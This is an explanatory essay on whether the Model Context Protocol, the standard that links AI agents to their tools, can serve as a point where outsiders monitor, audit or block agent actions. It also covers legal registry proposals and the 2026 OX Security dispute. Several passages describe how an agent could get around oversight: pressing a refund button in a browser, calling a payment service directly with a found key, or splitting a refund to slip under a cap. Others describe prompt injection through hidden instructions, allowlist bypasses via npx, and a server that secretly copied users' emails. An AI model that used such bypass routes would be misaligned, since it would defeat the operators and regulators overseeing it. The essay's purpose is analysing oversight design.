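# Open protocols between AI agents and their tools as a point of control for outside oversight

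## How an AI agent calls a tool, and where an outsider could watch or intervene

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions in ordinary software that search a database, send an email or move money. The model only produces text, so another program has to read that text, run the function and return the result. Since late 2024, more and more of this traffic has followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that anyone can read and write software for, so requests from very different agents and to very different tools now share a format. It is much less clear whether MCP also gives outsiders (a regulator, an auditor, a researcher, the company receiving the request) a usable place to see what agents do, or to stop them.

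The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaced one-off connectors with a shared format. Previously, a developer who wanted a model to read a company's files wrote a connector for that model and that file store, then another for the next pair. Ten applications and twenty tools could need two hundred connectors. With a shared format, each application and each tool implements the standard once, which makes thirty implementations. The AI developer Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

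Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP quickly. OpenAI supported it across its products from March 2025, according to Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond's *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), which compares agent protocols with the early internet. The paper cites a count of over 70,000 possible MCP servers by February 2026, about fifteen months after the protocol's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol, according to the AAIF's launch announcement (2025).

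Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in April 2025, carries messages between agents, as when a shop's agent hands a return over to a courier's agent. Most of the argument about oversight concerns MCP, which carries an agent's requests to its tools.

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program, a code editor or a shop's support software. The host contains one or more clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it can run on a remote machine or on the same laptop as the host.

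### A 400-dollar refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes that a 400-dollar coffee machine arrived broken. Before the conversation started, the client requested a list of tools from the shop's refund server. The server returned each tool's name, a description in plain English and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host now gives the model those descriptions together with the customer's message.

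The model may first call another tool to look up the order. It then outputs a call to the refund tool, with the arguments filled in, but no money has moved yet. The Model Context Protocol overview for developers says the host "intercepts" the call at this point, and the host's code determines what happens next. It can forward the call, ask a person first, lower the amount or drop the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The specification uses SHOULD, the standards term for a recommendation, rather than MUST, the term for a requirement, so a host that never asks anyone can still conform.

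If the host allows the call, the client sends the server a message like this. The tool and the order are invented, and the real message also includes some details about the client and the protocol version.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "A-1042",
      "amount_usd": 400,
      "reason": "arrived broken"
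    }
  }
}
```

The server has to validate these arguments, and the specification makes that a MUST, along with access controls and a limit on the rate of calls. It then turns the call into an ordinary request to the payment service, using the shop's credentials. The payment service applies rules of its own. Stripe, a large payment company, refuses to refund a charge twice or to refund more than is left on it, as Stripe's *Create a refund* explains. If all is well, the server replies:

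```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refunded $400.00 to the original card." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this to the conversation, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

A refusal can return by the same route, with `isError` set to true and a sentence of explanation. The specification recommends that clients pass such errors on to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This helps when the agent got a date format wrong, but it can weaken refusals as a control, because the explanation may tell the agent what to do differently. For example, an agent that runs into a 300-dollar limit may try two refunds of 200 dollars instead.

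The server can run locally or remotely. In the local version, the host starts the server as a second program on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through the operating system, a transport that the specification calls stdio. In the remote version, the server has a web address and the client sends it the same JSON over the web, a transport called Streamable HTTP. PayPal offers its refund tool both ways. The two versions look the same to the customer and the model, but not to an observer, because the remote call crosses the internet as an MCP message and the local call never leaves the machine. The local server does later send a request from the machine to the payment service, but that request is in the service's own format and need not show that MCP was involved.

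### Where someone could stand

Somebody could inspect the refund or interfere with it at several points. A tool registry is one of them, even though no call goes through it, because its owner can decide which tools agents find.

| Place | What someone there can see of the refund | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The customer's message, the tool descriptions, the call the model chose, later the reply | Refuse to answer; suspend the shop's account |
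| Host application | The whole conversation and every call to every server | Ask a person; change or drop the call |
| Operating system | Which programs run and which files and addresses they open; with effort, local messages | Block a program or an address |
| Gateway (a program between clients and servers) | The call and the reply, if the shop routes them through it | Log, change or refuse the call |
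| Network | For a remote server, the address, timing and size of the traffic; encryption hides the contents | Block the address |
| Tool server | The call and its arguments | Refuse the call; limit the rate |
| Payment service | The charge, the amount, the shop's account and its key | Refuse the refund; revoke the key |
| Public tool registry | The tool's published description | Remove the tool from the listing |

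The shop or companies it pays control the points where the most activity is visible. If the shop runs an openly available model on its own machines, there isn't even a separate model provider involved.

Systems further along the path also see less of the context, and this is deliberate. One design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the customer, but it also leaves the tool server unable to tell a deserved refund from one that a fraudster talked the agent into. The payment service can confirm that the charge exists and that 400 dollars remain on it, but it cannot confirm that a coffee machine broke. Agent protocols in general do little to close this gap. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them and found increasingly mature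 support for transport and message format, but few mechanisms for clarifying or verifying what a request means.

Sometimes even the tool's name reveals little about what the agent did. In 2025 the listing for Stripe's local server on npm, a public registry of software packages, had a separate entry for creating refunds. According to Stripe's developer guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the company's remote server now handles refunds through `stripe_api_write`, which also creates invoices, cancels subscriptions and deletes coupons. This is a general-purpose tool, meaning that it permits many actions its name does not reveal. Somebody who sees only the name learns only that an agent changed something at Stripe. Stripe also reads the arguments, so it can treat a refund differently from a coupon deletion, and its guide marks refund creation as needing human confirmation.

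Researchers can study a public registry without asking anyone for access. The directory of tools for Anthropic's Claude models lists over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. By going through such a directory, researchers can find tools whose descriptions look dangerous or misleading, but they can't see individual tool calls, such as the refund.

### Oversight, and by whom

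Monitoring means watching activity as it happens, such as through an alert when the shop's agent issues its fortieth refund in an hour. Auditing means checking records or systems afterwards, for instance by comparing the shop's log of agent refunds with the payment service's list. Enforcement means refusing an action or reversing it. A place can be good for one of these and useless for another. For example, a log that arrives a month late is fine for an audit but too late to stop a payment.

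Auditing doesn't require anyone to intercept the refund, but it depends on accurate records. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) considers reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. Its example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. The paper adds that computer systems rarely take this approach, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo both the logical damage and the internal record of it.

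Third-party oversight here means monitoring, auditing or enforcement by someone independent of both the agent's developer and its operator. This excludes operators that monitor their own agents.

Most of what companies sell as governance serves operators. The endorsements in the July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) are a fair sample. Microsoft advertises a single endpoint that brings tools together and centralises "governance, identity, and observability". The makers of FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, have a governance platform called Horizon. Another vendor looks forward to offering its customers better analytics on how agents use their servers. Stripe's controls also serve operators. A shop's administrator can turn off MCP access for the whole team or revoke a colleague's session, and Stripe's guide notes that a company's IT department may block outside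 MCP servers on devices and networks it manages.

These products are useful to a shop that is worried about its own agent. But a shop could also instruct its agent to stall valid claims until the refund deadline passes. The gateway may still log everything accurately, but the shop owns the log and a consumer regulator has no access to it. Even with access, the regulator might find no tool call that shows the harm, because the harm is a refund that the agent never issues.

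The payment service falls in between. Stripe is independent of the shop and the model's developer, and it sees each refund and can refuse it, so by the definition above it already provides a little third-party oversight. It can also increasingly distinguish agents from people. Stripe gave its customers until 30 November 2026 to replace older keys, after which its MCP server accepts only keys tagged as belonging to an agent or a sign-in through OAuth, a common web standard for granting limited access. Stripe could therefore count much of what agents do on its platform. But the shop is its paying customer, and MCP doesn't require anyone to report to a regulator.

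### Chokepoints and what slips past them

A chokepoint is a place that activity must pass through and where someone can observe or stop it. Bucknall and colleagues note that standard protocols provide an "opportunity for attribution, oversight, and certification", but MCP is a chokepoint only if agents' tool calls must pass through it.

Computer security has an old and strict version of the requirement, called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured an impenetrable wall around the protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In their simplest example, the wall is hardware between the processor and the memory that checks every reference a program makes. The program has no other way to reach the memory.

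An MCP gateway can check and block only the calls that pass through it, so something else has to stop the agent from going around it. If the shop's agent also has a browser logged in to the payment company's website, it can press the refund button there, and the gateway will never receive a refund request. If the agent can run code and find the shop's key, it can send requests directly to the payment service. A route that lets an agent act without its call passing the point of oversight is a bypass channel. The shop can close some of these channels by keeping the key out of the agent's reach or by blocking the website, but a regulator with access only to the gateway cannot.

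Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, but an MCP client simply reports its own name. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as a host does when it lets a user approve a tool once for all later calls.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings and did not expect every system to satisfy them. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted complete mediation among those that "have failed to thrive", while others became standard security practice. If single computer systems have seldom lived up to the principle, a protocol that connects thousands of companies' software is unlikely to. So it makes more sense to ask how much can bypass a given control point than whether everything must pass through it.

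A rough estimate needs only three numbers. Take all the harmful actions by some group of agents. Some share of them passes the point. Of those that pass, someone at the point can read some share. Of those that are readable, the person or program there recognises some share as harmful. Then:

share caught = share passing × share readable × share recognised

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.36. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 500 take another route, 100 pass in a form that nobody at the point can read, 40 look harmless, and 360 are caught. A perfect detector would raise the number caught only to 400. Keeping the same detector but getting 90 percent of harmful actions to pass the point would raise it to about 650. In this example, better detection helps least, though it is also what a company selling a gateway can most easily improve.

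The first number is easy to get wrong because it has to be the share of *harmful* actions that pass through the point, while people can usually measure only the share of all actions. The two shares may be close for honest mistakes. But a dishonest operator, or an agent trying to avoid a check, will tend to take harmful actions where nobody is looking, so a point that carries half of all traffic might carry very few of the harmful actions.

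A second point of observation helps less than it appears to, for much the same reason. Two points that each catch 36 percent would together catch 59 percent if their misses were unrelated. But misses are usually related. The agent that pressed the button in the browser, for example, avoided both the gateway and the tool server. The estimate also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal to a customer whose refund for a broken coffee machine is blocked, and it counts an action as caught even if the money has already gone.

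People disagree about whether and how to use this layout for oversight. Some think the bodies that write the protocol should build oversight into it, so that agents following the standard leave records that outsiders can check or send requests through a point where outsiders can refuse them. Others think the protocol should stay simple and that control belongs in the applications and services at each end, which have information about a request's purpose and can already refuse it. A third group opposes creating any shared point of control, because whoever comes to hold it, whether a government, a dominant company or an intruder, could use it to watch and block far more than harmful agents.

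## The case for building oversight into the protocol

Developers usually make an agent safer by changing the agent itself, for example by training its model to follow instructions or by filtering what the model learns from. People who want oversight built into shared protocols doubt that this is enough. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such changes to driver training. Roads also have traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect every driver, including the badly trained ones. The paper calls for an equivalent for agents, in the form of "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents deal with companies, people and each other. Some of these could be built into MCP itself, and others would operate alongside it.

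Proponents give two main reasons for building oversight into the protocol. First, developers still can't make a model reliably resist manipulation, so a company dealing with someone else's agent may want assurance that doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Second, an agent does harm through its interactions, so restricting those interactions also restricts the harm. Training might make the shop's refund agent harder to fool, but a cap on total refunds enforced outside the agent still holds after a fraudster has fooled it. The argument matters especially to outsiders such as Stripe, which can't retrain the shop's model but can set the terms on which agents access its service.

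Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's tools determine whether its model's inclination to misbehave has any effect. Agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed patient records, which they could do only because they had tools for it. A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools could deceive its user but couldn't delete anything itself. Stein therefore wants governments to extend oversight "beyond model outputs to the tool layer", and tested the idea in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Many agents also run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause failures at many companies at once, and the damage would depend on which tools those agents had.

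This seems right when the agent's own action causes the harm. It works less well when the agent persuades a person to act, or when the harm comes from a failure to act, as with the dishonest shop's stalled refunds.

### Agent channels and oversight layers

An agent channel is a separate route for agents into a service that people also use. It can be a software interface made for agents, and Chan and colleagues list MCP among the examples. It can also be built at a lower level of the network, as a reserved block of internet addresses or a separate routing system. A service could encourage agents to use the channel by allowing a higher rate of requests there than on its ordinary website.

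Once agent traffic is separate, the service can count what agents do and apply rules to them alone, such as a rule on undoing unintended actions. In an emergency, it can also cut off agents' access without cutting off people's. The emergency Chan and colleagues have in mind is a worm made of text or images, which hijacks any agent that reads it and uses that agent to spread. Stripe's agent-tagged keys already separate some agent traffic.

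Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a channel fails if too few agents use it, because monitoring then misses incidents and closing the channel leaves many agents running. They worry less about ordinary software using the channel, since the same rules would apply to it. But agents can write programs that contact a service on their behalf, which blurs the line between agent traffic and other software traffic. In 2025, agents had a reason to prefer a purpose-built channel because they were clumsy with websites made for people. Chan and colleagues expected that reason to fade and called for early action. Stein found that tools that let agents operate a browser or a whole computer were on the rise by early 2026.

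An oversight layer has a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface for intervening. Through the interface, the user, a manager or a trusted automated system could reject the agent's action or supply information it lacks. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions telling an agent to empty its user's bank account. The layer would flag the transfer, as a card issuer flags a strange purchase. It could also record who approved what, which helps to settle responsibility later, and its statistics on rejected actions could help insurers. A company can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other company has one, whereas agent IDs are useful only if other companies recognise them.

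The oversight layer's weak point is the overseer. People ignore warnings that come too often, and they tend to trust automated systems without checking. Boredom doesn't affect AI monitors, but they cost money to run, and a cheaper one may catch less. Chan and colleagues also doubt that the market will supply enough oversight. An AI company may hesitate to let users restrict activities that it profits from, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to see the information that the layer generates, which largely determines whether third parties can oversee agents.

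### IDs, identity binding and certification

An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent, meaning a running copy with its own user, history and tools. Knowing the model isn't enough, since two copies of it may be doing very different things for different people. An ID could show that several sub-agents, each with a harmless-looking part of a harmful task, came from the same agent. It could also connect incidents on different platforms, which an OAuth token can't do because it belongs to a single service.

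Identity binding ties an agent instance, or its actions, to a person or company. Somebody must verify the identity of that person or company and then link it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private, as internet providers do with their subscribers' details, which they may disclose in a criminal investigation.

Certification adds verifiable, revocable claims about an agent, such as which tools it has or how it handles confidential information. A cautious company could then refuse agents without the right certificate, which would give developers a reason to earn one.

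These measures carry risks. Attackers can steal IDs or use them to pick out valuable targets. Identity binding threatens anonymity, including that of whistleblowers. Certification has an especially discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because the certificate appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

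### One format for many agents

A shared format makes monitors easier to build, because the same program can read calls from a shop's refund agent and a hospital's booking agent. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar benefit from Agent Protocol, a standard from the company AGI, Inc. The protocol represents an agent's work as tasks and steps, so an external "control console" can start, monitor and analyse agents built in quite different ways. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes MCP and related protocols as all meant to make agents' capabilities "explicit, inspectable, and composable".

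Because the specification is public, anyone can also write tests without permission. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automated tools that scan MCP servers and certify them. The official MCP software kits could then warn users whose agent connects to an uncertified server, and large companies or government agencies could require certified servers for critical work.

There is a common format for calling tools, but not yet a common way to evaluate the calls. According to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), evaluation remains tied to particular development frameworks and to vendors' own monitoring platforms. The paper proposes a second, vendor-neutral format for testing an agent's outputs and tool calls, along with any audit information the evaluator is allowed to see. It presents its choice of fields as provisional, and someone would still have to give the evaluator access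 to them.

### Why early rules are cheaper

The argument for acting now comes mostly from the history of internet security. Encrypted web browsing had a published standard by 2000, but Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites defaulted to unencrypted connections in 2017. Encryption became widespread only with the help of free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate for federal websites. DNSSEC, which lets computers verify answers from the internet's directory of names, dates from 2005, and its adoption rate is still below 10 percent. In each case the technology worked, but switching cost money and the old insecure version remained available.

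MCP has already had a few such episodes. In March 2025 it added optional OAuth support, which relied on clients registering themselves with a server. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this registration correctly, and one study cited by Bucknall and colleagues found a flaw in it on 96.6 percent of the servers tested. The November 2025 specification switched to another method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

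In a second episode, in April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits pass the command that starts a local server straight to the operating system without validating it. One proposed fix would have restricted clients to starting verified servers, but it would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic answered that the protocol assumes a trustworthy configuration and that developers of host applications should add the safeguards.

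Bucknall and colleagues claim only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, not that they have shown one exists. Adding oversight later may be even harder than their examples suggest, because a website that adopts encryption protects its own customers, while a shop that keeps records for a regulator pays mostly for someone else's benefit. Without a legal requirement, adoption of oversight would probably be even slower.

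But early choices can also lock in mistakes, and a badly designed oversight feature could be hard to remove. Chan and colleagues point to the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic, with no proof that the information is true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube domestically and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Network operators have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of BGP.

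### What a regulator would still need

Most of these mechanisms immediately help the company that installs them, but a consumer regulator investigating the shop would need something more in each case.

| Mechanism | What a company can do with it alone | What the regulator would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight layer | The shop can stop its agent's mistakes | Access to the flags and decisions, or a say in the rules |
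| Agent channel | The payment service can count or suspend agent traffic | A duty on the service to report, or to suspend when told |
| Agent ID and identity binding | The payment service can turn away unidentified agents | A registry that must answer its requests |
| Certification | The shop can advertise good practice | A certifier that is independent of the shop |
| Common format | The shop can buy cheaper monitoring software | The calls themselves |

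MCP's message format supplies none of the entries in the last column. Work on public material, such as the published tools that Stein tracked, is the main kind that doesn't require access.

The same gap appears in an international research agenda that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including leading AI developers and government safety institutes, made infrastructure for agents one of their priorities. They found the most agreement on identifying agents. Tools for monitoring agents and intervening while they run mostly remained inside individual systems, which leaves them with the companies that operate those systems. The group's guidance on managing agents asks developers and deployers to keep records from which authorised parties can reconstruct what an agent did, but it doesn't give outsiders a general right to those records.

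### Legal proposals

Several legal scholars want the law to provide what the protocol lacks. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registering agents publicly, much as states register companies, so that an injured party knows whom to sue. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, so no regulator would need to sit between the agent and its tools. If an authority revoked the registration, law-abiding companies would have to stop dealing with the agent, which is why Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". Hadfield notes that private schemes can manage relations only among their own members and the parties to a transaction, so protecting third parties requires public registration.

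A later proposal by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), from a workshop in August, could start without new legislation. An agent would carry a pseudonymous identifier from a third-party registry, which could trace the agent to a responsible person. A company dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or query a profile with details such as the underlying model and what the agent is authorized to do. A neutral party could hold sensitive details in escrow and disclose them only through due process, if the agent caused harm. This scheme is easier to introduce and protects privacy better, but because checks are optional, revoking an identifier would stop an agent only at companies that chose to check.

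*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry that attracts operators with legal protections instead of compelling them to join. The highest of its three tiers requires a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside against future claims. The scheme should appeal to operators who want to look reliable, but it offers less to those who profit from being hard to find.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) doubt that better technical protocols will ever settle the legal questions. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but they can't establish who bears legal responsibility or whether that person validly granted the authority. They propose registering agents as legal objects tied to identified people or companies, and having software evaluate the applicable legal terms each time an agent acts. Their design comes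 closest to checking every action, but it still needs a formal threat model and empirical validation, and it would not cover agents whose operators never join.

Even a perfect registry would leave questions of liability open. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor avoid. Chan and colleagues describe their infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms", not a complete solution. They concede that no intermediary can monitor an agent running on its operator's own machine. For such agents, they would rely partly on incident reports from whoever dealt with the agent, such as the shop's customers whose refunds never came.

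## The case for leaving control to the applications and services at each end

Engineers who want MCP to stay simple would leave checks to the host application, the operating system or the service that performs the action, because each has information the protocol lacks.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) set out this reasoning for computer networks. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. On the first computer, the program reads the file and hands it to the network, which splits it into packets and carries them across. On the second, the program reassembles the file and writes it to disk. A disk may return bad data, the software may garble the file while copying it, the network may lose a packet, and either computer may crash halfway through. Even if the network never lost a packet, the program would still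 have to guard against the other failures.

A careful program therefore checks the result. It stores the file with a checksum, a number computed from the contents that almost certainly changes if they do. After the transfer, the second computer reads the file back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to the first, which starts again if the checksums differ. This catches errors from any source, so the network's own guarantee doesn't make the result any more correct. Saltzer and his colleagues generalised this into the end-to-end argument: if a job can be done "completely and correctly" only with information that the application has, the network can't do it alone.

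A partial check in the middle can do harm if people rely on it. At MIT, the gateways between several local networks checked each packet on each hop, and programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, which the owners had to repair by comparing the files with old printed listings.

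Saltzer and colleagues did think that checks at the lower level could save work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37 percent of the time, and a file of 500 less than 1 percent of the time. Resending the whole file after every failure soon becomes impractical, so it helps to catch some errors earlier. Similarly, a gateway that drops malformed refund calls may save the payment service some work, but the service still has to check the calls that get through.

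### Who knows what about the refund

Suppose the shop's agent calls the refund tool on a remote server and the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, the client has to resend a lost request under a new ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so the second attempt looks like a second refund to a gateway. The payment service has a record of the charge, so it will refuse to refund the 400 dollars twice. Saltzer and colleagues explained in 1984 that a repeated request looks like a new message to the network, so only the application can recognise the duplicate.

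The payment service also has incomplete information. If the shop refunds 100 dollars of a 400-dollar charge and the client repeats the request, enough money remains on the charge for the second refund to go through too, unless the tool server labelled both attempts as the same request. Only the shop knows what the customer ordered, and only the customer can be sure that the machine arrived broken. So "the end" is a different party for each question, and Saltzer and colleagues warned that identifying the ends takes care.

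The host, by contrast, can see which tools the agent is combining. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content can get the agent to send out the private data. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers pointed out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on the other tools in the session. A tool server can't assess that risk because it can't see the other servers.

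All of this assumes that the people running at least one end want the check to work. Those running a file transfer want an intact file, and those running a payment service don't want to pay twice. A regulator investigating a dishonest shop can't assume this of the people running the shop's software. Saltzer and colleagues briefly considered a similar case, and accepted that a network might automatically encrypt all traffic, in addition to any encryption by the applications, to keep a misbehaving program from leaking data. They called the end-to-end argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule".

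The argument is most useful for third-party oversight when an independent company runs one of the ends, as Stripe does for refunds. It helps much less when the shop runs both ends, for example when its agent uses a local tool to search the shop's own customer files.

### Blocking on the internet

The Internet Architecture Board, which sets the long-term technical direction for internet standards, later published an analysis of where to block unwanted traffic such as malware, spam and illegal websites. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016, RFC 7754) compares three places to do it. A network operator can drop the traffic. An intermediary can withdraw something the service depends on, as when a registry takes away a website's name. Or software at the endpoint, such as a browser, can refuse to connect.

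They concluded that endpoints should do the filtering wherever possible, preferably in response to warnings about harmful services. An endpoint has more context, so it can block more precisely. Blocks by networks and intermediaries are more likely to affect bystanders, for instance when many websites share one address, and users can often get around them. CircleID (2016) similarly concluded that blocking close to the edge may minimise the global impact, while a local routing change can affect traffic around the world. A Pakistani provider took down YouTube in 2008 by making such a change.

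For agents, the equivalent would be a shared list of dangerous tool servers that every host checks before connecting. This could work well for users who want protection from theft. But it would do little to stop an operator who wants to use a dangerous tool, because that operator can use a host that ignores the list.

### What MCP leaves to others

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification sets out several safety principles, including that users should control what happens to their data and that hosts must get consent before invoking any tool. It then states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that implementers build consent flows and access controls into their own software. The consent rule is also weaker than it looks, because its "must" is in lower case and the specification gives the word its formal meaning only in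 capitals.

The maintainers take the same view of tool annotations, which are labels a server can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A server could label a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In their March post, the maintainers wrote that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls, authorization or a sandbox, which confines a program to a limited part of the machine. They added that, in practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

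The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is also dropping some functions. Its July revision deprecated the logging feature and referred developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. But MCP's security group describes interceptors, which inspect or change messages between client and server, as the primary enforcement point for security decisions at runtime.

### The OX Security dispute

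The April 2026 dispute over how MCP's official software kits start local servers tested this division of labour. Running whatever command the configuration contains may be harmless on a developer's own laptop, since the developer could type the same command by hand. It becomes dangerous when someone else can influence the configuration.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes some AI frameworks whose web interfaces let a visitor insert a command without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, an attacker could use hidden instructions to run a command without the user doing anything. OX, which sells security products, ran its own commands on six live platforms.

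OX suggested restricting clients to verified servers, each described in a manifest, and letting them run only commands on an approved list. It argued that either change would protect every project built on the kits. A milder proposal, one of four that flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* attributes to OX, would have made developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a host could launch servers with changeable arguments.

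Anthropic stood by its assumption that the configuration is trustworthy and called the behaviour "expected". The Model Context Protocol project then clarified in its *Security Policy* that a malicious local server can already run any code once started, and that the local transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that isolation themselves. The manifest rule would have broken existing local servers until their developers published manifests, and client developers would have had to enforce the rule, as Bucknall and colleagues point out.

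Anthropic answers with an end-to-end argument. The kit can't distinguish a user's command from one that came from a stranger on a web page, but the host application can. The proposed checks would also have missed some attacks. The framework Upsonic already had a list of approved commands, and OX got past it through the arguments to npx and npm, approved programs that can fetch and run other software. Verified manifests would not easily catch a server that becomes malicious later. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server.

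But the applications' own checks weren't reliable either. OX listed flaws in ten products, and developers had patched only three of those products when it published. Anthropic's reasoning explains why a host needs its own checks, but not why the kits shouldn't have a safer default. The "dangerous mode" switch would have left the decision with the host's developer and probably broken much less than the manifest rule.

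The compatibility argument has also weakened. Three months after the dispute, the maintainers released a revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as containing breaking changes. It removed sessions and the opening handshake between client and server. It also introduced a policy of keeping features available for at least twelve months after deprecation, and a safer way of launching servers could be phased in on that schedule. But although a client can support the old and new message formats side by side, a manifest rule protects users only once clients refuse servers without a manifest.

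### Thousands of places to inspect

If every application and service runs its own checks, an outsider has thousands of places to inspect and no common standard to judge them by. Microsoft complained in April 2026 that MCP has no built-in point for checking a call against a policy before it runs. It argued that mature systems protect sensitive resources with central checks and don't rely on each application to behave correctly. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wrote in May that MCP's "flexible and underspecified design" gives implementers freedom but creates ambiguity about safe use.

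The results can be uneven, as the OX findings show. OX considered five popular coding tools vulnerable (Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI), but only Windsurf's flaw required no user action. Even companies have trouble keeping track of the servers their own developers connect. McLuckie (2026), writing for the AAIF, describes developers who connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before the team responsible for the company's systems could ask about them, and a regulator would know less about those servers than that team did.

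Microsoft's own remedy is a gateway toolkit that can check both MCP calls and ordinary software requests against rules each company chooses. This gives the company a central check without changing the protocol, but like other gateways, it serves its operator.

Defenders of dispersed control can reply that an outsider doesn't need to inspect every place. If a few hosts and large services handle most of what agents do, a regulator could set requirements for those and leave the rest alone. There is some support for this, since the maintainers name Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic among the companies that build both hosts and servers at scale. But this list doesn't show what share of agent activity these companies handle. Server counts don't show this either, because most of the 70,000 possible servers Stein identified could be nearly idle.

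To support the reply, someone would need to measure the share of tool calls that each large host and each large service handles. The figures should separate kinds of action, since one payment can matter more than a thousand file searches. They would also need to cover agents that companies build for themselves and actions that don't go through MCP. Harmful use may still be distributed quite differently from tool calls overall. Incident records could help if they included the host that ran the agent and the service that carried out the action.

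A regulator would also need evidence that the large hosts' checks work. It could send the same test calls through each host and compare which ones each host blocks, refers to a person or lets through. If the reply is right, those few hosts and services are already chokepoints, even though nobody designed the protocol to create them.

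## The case against creating a point of control at all

Opponents of a shared point of control doubt that anyone can allow its use for oversight while preventing its abuse. If a consumer regulator could read every tool call that shops' agents send to payment services, it could quickly spot a shop whose agent was charging customers twice. But a less scrupulous government could use the same access to list everyone who had bought a banned book, and an intruder could steal all the records.

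Much of this argument comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocols and publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs.

### Wiretapping

In the late 1990s, phone calls were starting to move onto the internet. Many countries required phone companies to help the police with wiretaps, so equipment makers built wiretapping features into their products. Some members of an IETF group working on a phone switch asked whether their standard should include such features too. The IETF's leaders opened a mailing list to discuss the question, which nearly 500 people joined, and then raised the question at a plenary meeting. Few people spoke strongly in favour and many spoke against, but a sizable part of the room abstained.

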